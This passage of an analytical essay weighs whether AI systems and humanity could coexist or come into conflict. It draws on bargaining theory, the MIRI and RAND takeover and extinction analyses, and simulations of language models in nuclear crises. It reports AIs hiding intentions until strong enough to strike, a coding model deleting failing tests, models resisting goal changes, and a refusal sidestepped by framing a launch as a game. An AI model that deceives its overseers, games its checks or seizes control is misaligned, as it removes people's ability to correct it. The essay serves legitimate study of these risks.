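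The proposal does not depend on punishing a traitor, so it avoids the problem shown by Fearon's gunslingers, that repeated dealings cannot keep the peace when one betrayal kills the victim. It makes the partner worth more alive, so it can work for as long as humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that could be a long time, because even an AI that was better at everything might leave the upkeep of its servers to humans and save its computing power for more valuable work. They accept that this fails if the AIs run short of something that humans need to live, such as energy.

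One remaining objection is that the payoff of 5,000 for a surprise attack assumes that the victim cannot do much in return. In 1962 both sides could retaliate, so a surprise attack would have been disastrous for the attacker too. If humans and AIs had the same power to retaliate, peace could hold without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would give other results, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case. Their finding that war is the default therefore depends on the assumption that striking first benefits the attacker.

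The other objection is that AIs with property could buy more computing power and eventually become too strong to need human partners. Salib and Goldstein would ban AIs from improving themselves without supervision, buying weapons or copying themselves freely, and would base fines on how much a violation helped an AI toward an unbeatable position. These rules would slow the shift in power, which Fearon's theory suggests is the right aim. But humans who doubted the rules would work would still have a reason to attack before AIs grew stronger.

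*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing to give AIs inalienable ownership of the computers they need to exist. It argues that they would keep the bargain partly because it would also protect them from one another. But inalienable ownership would make it hard to take the computers back if the bargain failed. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to keep shutdown lawful by having courts weigh an AI's rights against human safety, as they already weigh one person's rights against another's.

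### Coexistence as the normal outcome

A more hopeful argument is that rivals usually don't try to destroy each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the infants alone. Humans could probably wipe out most jellyfish but swim somewhere else instead. Criminal gangs fight at the edges of their territories, but seldom until one side is wiped out. Destroying a rival tends to get harder as it proceeds, because the survivors hide, adapt and hit back. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy humans, but also easier to avoid them or work with them.

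This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that conflicting goals must end in a war of extermination, but it is much weaker as a basis for estimating probabilities. Most species that live peacefully beside humans want few of the same resources, whereas an AI population would want electricity, land and chips. Humans have destroyed many rainforest species without hostility, because they wanted the land. In the closest precedent for two populations of similar intelligence sharing a territory, the Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, although researchers still dispute why.

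Coexistence can be very dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union coexisted from 1945 to 1991, a period that included the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962.

### How an AI would differ from a rival state

Copying an agent could remove a source of safety, since some of the safety in 1962 came from people who disagreed. On B-59, Savitsky consulted two other officers before he decided to surface. Three copies of Savitsky, in the same heat and with the same information, would probably have agreed. This weakens Deutsch's argument, because criticism works best among different minds, and it weakens any safeguard that has one AI check another of the same kind. It supports Karnofsky's argument, since identical systems may find it easier to coordinate, although copies that work for different owners on different tasks might come to want different things. Copying also weakens deterrence, because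 destroying a data centre is a smaller loss if backups exist elsewhere, whereas Moscow and New York could not be restored from a backup.

**Speed.** Kennedy used six days of secrecy to decide against an air strike. An AI working at 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, could do more than a year and a half of thinking in that time. It might use the time to find a settlement, but humans would struggle to follow the negotiation, and any court weighing a shutdown would be far too slow. Speed could also make power shift faster, and promises are hardest to trust when power shifts quickly. Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that the same technology will speed up human thought. It may, but people would have to adopt it about as fast as AIs improved, and an AI can move to a faster computer in an afternoon.

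**Fear of death.** Kennedy and Khrushchev settled largely because the prospect of war frightened them. An AI might not feel that fear, but it could still be deterred if it expected to lose something it wanted. An AI with long-term goals would usually fail to achieve them if humans destroyed it, and Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing systems resisted attempts to change their goals. A single copy is harder to deter because it could sacrifice itself for a goal that other copies would keep pursuing. The lack of fear could also make an AI safer. One of the main dangers on the submarine B-59 was that the men were exhausted and breathing foul air, and an AI does not panic in such conditions. An AI with no wish to preserve itself or its goals might also let people switch it off.

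**Machines do not need a habitable planet.** Nuclear winter threatens humans because it would ruin harvests. Machines need electricity, cooling and spare parts, so failed harvests would harm them only through the people who keep them running. A nuclear war would still be very bad for an AI population, since it would destroy power grids and chip factories along with cities. But while a state that released an engineered disease would endanger its own people, an AI could release one without damaging any servers. An equal with such a weapon could be more dangerous than the Soviet Union was, even if it were no more capable overall.

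That weapon would also hurt the AIs until robots could replace the people who run the power stations, mines and chip factories the AIs depend on. Humans who knew they were losing could also destroy the data centres. A coequal AI would therefore have something to lose.

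## The risk from an agent more capable than humanity

An AI as capable as humanity would have something to lose in a war with humans, but a more capable agent, one that would usually win a conflict of goals with all of humanity, might have very little to lose. Human safety would then depend mostly on its goals.

Gorillas already live with a more capable agent, humanity. The two lineages split about 10 million years ago and still share almost 98 percent of their genes, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Yet gorillas now have little future beyond what humans allow them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible*, according to the NZ Herald. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the human version as the problem of keeping power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves.

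The comparison with gorillas shows that a species can lose control of its future without anyone hating it, since a farmer who clears a forest usually has nothing against the gorillas in it. The comparison is less useful for predicting what an AI would want. Unlike gorillas, who did not design humans, people decide whether to build AI systems and how to train them. Gorillas also still exist, partly because some humans care about them.

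### Four premises

The argument that a more capable AI would be a disaster for humanity needs four premises:

1. AI could become able to win a conflict with all of humanity.
2. Such an AI would have goals that conflict with human survival or control.
3. It would act on those goals, whatever the cost to humans.
4. Humans could neither stop it nor deter it.

If each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 6 percent. The most confident version of the argument is *The Problem*, by the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon, which requires the premises to average more than 97 percent.

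### Could an AI become that capable?

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can add computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, took three days to progress from knowing nothing about the game to playing better than any human, without studying any human games.

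MIRI pictures a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at everything, as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists working at 10,000 times normal speed. It would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects it to defeat humanity for the same reason a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, and that physical events happen at their own pace. MIRI partly agrees, noting that a car a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. But it expects a fast thinker to plan each test as carefully as designers plan space probes, and to favour tiny machines or microorganisms because experiments with them are quicker.

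How much faster an AI could do research depends heavily on how long the experiments would still take. Suppose experiments take up a tenth of research time today. Thinking 10,000 times faster would then make research only about ten times faster, because the experiments would take as long as before. If better planning also cut experiment time to a tenth, research would go about a hundred times faster. Even at ten times the speed, an AI would make a century of progress in ten years, but humans would have years to notice what was happening.

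Pinker also doubts that "exceeding human-level intelligence" means much, because intelligence is a collection of skills suited to different problems. Russell points out in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but this has not protected them from us. The outcome of a conflict depends on power, which Russell defines as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

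Several older objections were about timing, and progress has since made them outdated. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and expected plenty of time to design safeguards. Pinker's later essay described AI systems as confined to problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning. As late as 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reported no sign of the rapid improvement that language models had shown in 2022 and 2023.

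By 2026, AI systems were proving new theorems and carrying out long software projects. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities." Altman has a commercial interest in that claim, but AI systems did prove the theorems. People who worry about AI misjudged its pace too. In 2022 Russell called the language understanding of current systems "often parrot-like" and thought that general-purpose AI would need several conceptual breakthroughs. Despite this progress, Pinker's point about the pace of the physical world still mostly stands.

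### Would its goals conflict with human survival?

Developers train a modern AI by adjusting its internal settings until it behaves as they want. They do not write its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food.

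Researchers have seen small failures of this kind in AI. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad argues that such cases fall far short of supporting the premise. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to care so little about humans, or so much about something else, that it would accept humanity's permanent loss of control. Most of the known failures involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a great deal about what people value. Russell imagined an AI that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would consider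 this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

MIRI answers that an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes, just as training a tiger not to eat you does not make it want you to live. Russell likewise argues that a machine could know that its plan was causing problems for people and still not treat those effects as problems, because nobody had included them in its goals.

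Thorstad's test weakens the old fear of a machine too literal-minded to understand its orders, and newer models understand orders even better. But a model can understand an order and still not follow it. In the online debate under *The Problem*, one participant cited a coding model that deleted failing tests instead of fixing the code. The model could surely have explained what its user wanted, and AI agents have since committed more serious misconduct. Still, deleting a test is far less serious than sacrificing humanity, so Thorstad's question about how badly an AI's goals would go wrong remains open.

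### Would it act on them?

An AI with the wrong goals might still have no wish to dominate anyone. Pinker argues that stories of robot takeovers "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." Humans compete for dominance because natural selection favored it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun similarly argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do, and that AI never needed to evolve a survival instinct. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

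Those who fear AI agree that intelligence does not determine what an agent wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Russell quotes, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, intelligence alone would not make an agent want to dominate people or be kind to them.

Russell adds that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. Like staying on, having money, computing power and freedom from interference is useful for nearly every goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which feels no hatred for its opponent but takes the opponent's pieces because that helps it win.

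Thorstad objects that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it, and may pursue some power without seeking enough to ruin humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because fairness and other people also matter. Most people want some money, but hardly anyone seriously tries to rule the world.

Instrumental convergence is more convincing for a very powerful agent than for a weak one. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney models an agent whose final goals are unknown. In many situations, the agent's options cannot be ranked by power, because each gives it more influence over some outcomes and less over others. But an option that gives almost complete control is useful for almost any final goal, because an agent that can bring about any outcome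 can bring about the one it prefers.

Suppose an AI can either accept the present world or try to seize control. Success would bring its favourite outcome, which it rates at 1, and failure its least favourite, which it rates at 0. It does better on average by trying whenever its chance of success is higher than its rating of the present world. If its goals are random, and that rating is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an AI with a 5 percent chance of success has a 5 percent chance of wanting to try, and one with a 95 percent chance of success has a 95 percent chance of wanting to try. A more capable AI is therefore more likely to want to seize control, as well as more likely to succeed if it tries.

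But developers do not choose goals at random. An AI that cared enough about people to rate a world under human control at 0.99 would not try to take over, even with a 95 percent chance of success. Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to train AIs to have such goals. Capability alone does not imply a motive, and the progress of 2026 has not changed that. But the example suggests that the more certain an AI is of winning, the more closely its goals must match ours for it to leave us in control.

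### Could humans stop it in time?

The most obvious safeguard is to switch the machine off. Alan Turing suggested this but had little confidence in it. Russell thinks a superintelligent machine would already have taken steps to prevent this, and compares switching it off to beating a champion Go program "just by putting stones on the right squares."

A better hope is to correct an AI's goals while it is still too weak to resist. Critics in the debate under *The Problem* argued that several years with AIs of roughly human ability would give people time to study them and use them for safety research. One thought three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

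Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied by comparing AI to a dragon raised in a city. People can learn a lot while it is small, but they must be right the first time about how it will behave once it can burn the city down, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. A critic answered that new circumstances are a problem only if they differ in a way that matters, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic said Yudkowsky therefore has to show what the relevant difference would be.

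One likely difference, which the critic accepted, is that an AI that wants power has a reason to behave well until it can take it. Good behaviour by weak AIs is therefore much more reassuring if researchers can also show that the AIs are not pretending.

MIRI's essay is weak on how long AIs are likely to stay near human ability. MIRI writes that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. A critic replied that this was false of chess, essay writing and computer code, and a defender of the essay called the passage "decidedly hyperbolic." Humans may therefore have years to work with AIs of roughly their own ability, though they could still waste that time.

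### Why deterrence could fail

A weaker side can deter a stronger one by threatening something the stronger side fears to lose. The Soviet Union deterred the United States in the early 1960s despite having fewer warheads. Humans could threaten an AI's data centres, power stations and chip factories.

A threat to destroy the power grid could deter an AI only if humans knew who was attacking them and still had working weapons. MIRI expects a superintelligent adversary to hide its abilities and intentions, and to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. An American spy plane photographed the missiles in Cuba, but aerial photographs would not reveal stolen copies of an AI running in rented data centres. The AI might also doubt that humans would carry out the threat, because destroying the grid would cause them terrible harm.

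Fearon's theory of bargaining gives an idea of how much humans could keep if their threat were weak. If an AI has a 99 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would do it damage equal to 5 percent of what is at stake, fighting is worth 94 percent of the stakes to it. It would therefore accept a peaceful division that left humans up to 6 percent. If the damage were only 0.1 percent, humans could keep at most about 1 percent.

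Humans might need only a small share of the Earth's resources to live. An AI that cared nothing for people could still leave them alone if it would lose more by fighting them than it would gain by taking their share. But nothing would stop it from attacking once it stood to lose less from a war. MIRI also warns that an AI's rapidly growing industry could produce enough heat and waste to make the planet uninhabitable within months, even if the AI no longer saw humans as a threat.

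Trade might also give an AI a reason to stay at peace with humans. Salib and Goldstein hope that even an AI that was better than humans at everything would find some human work worth buying. MIRI answers that a stronger party stops trading when it would gain more by taking over. It points out that once people had cars, they replaced their horses and turned the surplus into glue. Humans would start from a better position than horses because they own property. But property protects its owner only while someone enforces the law, and a more capable AI could decide whether anyone did.

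### An enemy that could pursue survivors

A nuclear war stops when the two sides run out of weapons or the will to use them. The survivors then face hunger and cold, but not necessarily an enemy still trying to kill them. An AI might hunt down the survivors of its first attack. A disaster that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive, and three more attacks that each killed 99 percent of the survivors would leave about 80. Each attack would probably be harder than the last, because survivors would scatter and hide.

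This could outweigh a large difference in the chance of conflict. Suppose a full-scale nuclear war has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction, and a war with a more capable AI has a 50 percent chance. The overall risk of extinction from the two wars would then be equal if the war with the AI were a fiftieth as likely.

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American think tank known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove that hypothesis wrong.

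They examined three routes. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions on each.

| Route | Main obstacle | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Firing all 12,000 or so warheads would probably still leave survivors | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered diseases | Isolated communities could escape, and even a disease that killed 99.99 percent would leave more than 800,000 people | Possible, but the team could not say whether it was likely |
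| Very powerful greenhouse gases | Someone would have to make a few hundred million tonnes without being stopped | A true extinction threat, though AI's role in it is unclear |

The team also concluded that an AI would need all four of these capabilities to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid detection
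- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The fourth may be the hardest to acquire. An AI that released a deadly disease would still have to find isolated communities after the people who kept its power stations running had died. RAND expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down before the AI could finish.

Success in mathematics and programming has done little to remove this obstacle, because an AI would need robots that could repair power lines, run mines and make more robots. Pinker wrote that without human cooperation an AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat." He understates what an AI could do while it can still hire or deceive people, but his point is a strong objection to any plan that kills everyone.

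RAND claims that extinction would require intent, which conflicts with MIRI's view that humans could die as a side effect of an AI's other projects. RAND's study does not settle this disagreement because industrial expansion by machines was not one of the three routes it examined. RAND did recognise that an attacker might combine methods and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

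*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply published by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. For example, the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its 9 million people. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction at any time and by any means.

The reply is right that taking control could require far fewer deaths than extinction, and a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition even if nobody died. The reply also weakens RAND's point about maintainers, since an AI in charge could make people build the robots that would replace them. But an AI that had won would have less reason to kill people, because they would no longer be much of a threat. And the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, whereas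 an AI would first need a comparable way to enforce its orders.

The Observatory also asks why a more capable AI would limit itself to three methods that humans had thought of. One commenter on the reply fairly asked for an example of a fourth. The lack of one is only mildly reassuring, because a danger can exist before anyone knows about it, as nuclear winter did in 1962.

In Scientific American, Vermeer rejects a halt to AI development, arguing that people value its likely benefits too much to give them up to avoid a highly uncertain risk. Vermeer recommends research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. Most of these measures would also make humans less dangerous to themselves.

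### Would a more capable agent have learned restraint?

An older argument about extraterrestrials is some reason to hope that more capable agents would be restrained. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that any civilisation humans heard from would probably be much older than ours, and would have long survived having the power to destroy itself. Amodei's essay on AI opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask the aliens how they got through this "technological adolescence."

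The reasoning about survival is good. A civilisation with a constant 1 percent yearly risk of destroying itself has only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years, so one that has lasted that long has almost certainly had a much lower risk. But a civilisation that is unlikely to destroy itself can still be dangerous to others. It might have survived because a single ruler crushed every rival, or because it destroyed any neighbour that could threaten it.

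A newly built AI would not have faced any such test. It could become extremely powerful within a few years, largely by learning from people, without ever having to control that power. Its makers would have tested it in other ways and kept the versions that behaved well, but an AI that was only pretending could pass those tests too. Decades of good behaviour would be better evidence, provided the AI could have taken control in that time and chose not to.

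## How AI systems decide in simulated nuclear crises

No AI system has decided whether to launch a nuclear weapon, so the evidence on whether one would have held back in the place of Kennedy, Khrushchev or Arkhipov comes from simulations. In these, researchers give language models the role of leader or adviser and record their choices.

In a Brookings essay, Michael O'Hanlon gives a reason to expect less restraint from a machine. He argues that the people who kept the peace in 1962 and 1983 went beyond the doctrine of their day. American doctrine treated the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers, and no sensor could rule out warheads on the missiles in Cuba, so the "cautious" course was to destroy the missiles before they were ready. O'Hanlon thinks Kennedy resisted because he had seen combat in the Second World War and had watched his government bungle the Bay of Pigs landing by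 Cuban exiles trying to overthrow Castro. In 1983 Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than the five missiles his system reported. During Able Archer, the American general Leonard Perroots understood why the Soviet Union was readying real warheads and advised his superiors not to do the same.

O'Hanlon's argument applies to a machine that has learned only doctrine. But language models also learn from memoirs, histories of the crisis and accounts by survivors of Hiroshima, and a program could make Petrov's inference about the number of missiles. Being human did not stop some of Kennedy's advisers from wanting to bomb Cuba. O'Hanlon concedes that a very good AI might have shown restraint, perhaps more than some people would have.

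### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union between 1958 and 1962. One state has a young, image-conscious president and 1,944 warheads. The other has an unpredictable premier of humble origins, a much larger army and 347 warheads. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

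Each turn had three stages:

1. The model assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its opponent.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, and the one that escalated further usually gained territory. The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, which were described to them only in words. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten were nuclear, from an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

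Payne also added accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear action, even an announcement, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only that side learned that the change was an accident.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. When a model played a copy of itself, Payne counted both sides.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
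|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and at least one made a strategic nuclear threat in 76 percent. Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold." Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves.

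All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of the accident rule. In one case it had chosen a final warning, one step below all-out war. In the other it had chosen a series of tactical strikes, three steps below, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets."

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action the models took was to return forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of their moves. In 1962 both Kennedy and Khrushchev made concessions.

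That contrast is partly a product of the game. Every gain for one side was a loss for the other, and the ladder had no option for trading concessions, so players could not make the kind of deal that ended the Cuban crisis. The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, players read that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another, that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction." A player who believed this had little reason to concede. The complete absence of concessions is still striking, but it is weak evidence of what the models would do if offered a deal.

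### Accidents and deadlines

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, criticises the accident rule. Accidents, which happened 46 times in 21 games, could only escalate the crisis, and Payne included their results in each model's totals. This one-sidedness has some basis in history, since the accidents of October 1962 also pushed toward war. But the post is right that the totals should separate each model's choices from the effects of accidents. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it twice escalated far enough for a single accident to cause one, the same risk that made high alert dangerous in 1962.

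A side that escalated by accident could have said so publicly, but in several games Claude reasoned that the accident could be useful. In one, it wrote that the accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing." After the loss of the U-2 over Cuba, Kennedy would have found it hard to stay patient with an opponent who exploited his patience.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. In an open-ended game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons and finished their game in seven turns.

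Payne cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effects of the scenarios themselves, because only some scenarios had deadlines. Even so, a model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline may not be restrained in a crisis like the Cuban one, where the missiles were closer to being ready every day.

### One decision at a time

Payne had earlier found almost the opposite in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025). He gave models crisis scenarios in which they could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. The models escalated only once in more than 700 decisions.

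*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, also found little nuclear use. The researchers asked eight models from American and Chinese developers to advise real states. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the state and adding sentences, then asked each model every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

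In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common. Together, nuclear threats and use ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

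Part of the gap between this result and Payne's arises because each of his games included many decisions. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of resulting in nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in nearly half of the games. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes Payne's models as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time," but that figure is the share of games in which nuclear weapons were used. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 percent of its actions.

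The rest of the gap is probably because the models in the benchmark faced no opponent who could answer a threat with a bigger one, and had no score to win.

The models also gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy between states. Three models chose nuclear threats or use significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when given extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike.

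An AI in Arkhipov's place might therefore have opposed a launch on one run and supported it on the next. Nobody knows whether people would be more consistent, because nobody can rerun October 1962 and the benchmark has no human answers for comparison. A single question can also misjudge someone who needs time to think. If asked on 16 October, Kennedy would probably have recommended bombing Cuba. AI Frontiers notes that many of the most dangerous American options came up in those first days and that the advisers later dropped them.

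### The same decision in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language a prompt is written in changes the decision. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest for a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its opponent, Beta, had none, so a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, but did not mention civilians or morality. Each model faced three situations in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and Touchent ran each combination 30 times.

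The table shows how often five of the models launched, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing badly | Tied | Alpha winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

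The other four models launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every situation and language. Using Japanese made a difference only for models that sometimes did not launch in English.

In a further test on Claude Sonnet, the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. With Alpha winning easily, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when the prompt was in English and it was told to reason in English. When Touchent kept the English prompt but asked for reasoning in Japanese, the rate fell to 37 percent. With both in Japanese, it was 7 percent. Claude Opus had translated the prompts, which could have changed their tone, but this cannot explain the drop to 37 percent because that prompt was still in English.

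Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on victims. The models' reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral duty or millions of lives, though it almost never mentioned Hiroshima. Even in English, when Alpha was winning easily, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which its reasoning used moral words, compared with 11 of the 17 in which it did not. Moral words were associated with restraint in these runs, but this does not prove that they caused it.

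These launch rates are a poor guide to a crisis like that of 1962, when both sides could retaliate. The nearest human precedent is August 1945, when the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, used them, though in the middle of a world war. The high rates are therefore not evidence that machines are more ruthless than people.

The models had also been told they were playing a game. Several, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part once the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. This suggests that the simulations overstate how readily a model would recommend a real launch, and that someone could get around a refusal by presenting a real decision as a game.

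Instructions can also make models more restrained. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day war game among eight simulated countries. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about ways to de-escalate cut the model's average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. They tested only one small model, with ten games per setting, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

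If a few words can add or remove restraint, much of the responsibility lies with whoever writes them. In all of these studies, the models pursued goals set by the researchers, so the results are mainly about AI as an instrument of human governments and reveal little about what a misaligned AI with its own goals would do. Developers have also replaced the leading models in these tests with newer ones, which could behave better or worse in a crisis.

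### Comparisons with human players

AI Frontiers quotes a newspaper headline that AI models were "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts" and calls it accurate. Payne's study cannot support that claim because no humans played his game.

The closest comparison with experts is an older study with no nuclear options. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with teams simulated by three OpenAI models in the same crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon select targets.

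When the models simulated discussions within a team, the players hardly disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony." A crew that agreed so readily would lack the safeguard that consultation provided on the submarine B-59. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six more recent models with groups of American graduate students in four simulated crises, including one over Taiwan and one in the Arctic. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent, about what random choices would have produced, since each question had three to six options. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The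 models still explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability, so the tone of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to how severe its actions will be.

Cold War records give the best evidence on how people make decisions about nuclear weapons. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified war games in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war. The players decided against launching, partly to avoid retaliation but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. When the American military tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" and nuclear use increased, according to research that Lamparth and colleagues cite. Those programs had little in common with language models, and neither they nor the officials played Payne's scenarios, so this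 is only weak evidence that machines are less restrained than people.

### What a game leaves out

Payne suggests that the models may have crossed the nuclear threshold so readily because they lack the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt. A simulation cannot supply that fear, because if both sides in Payne's game choose all-out war, the game ends and the models lose nothing.

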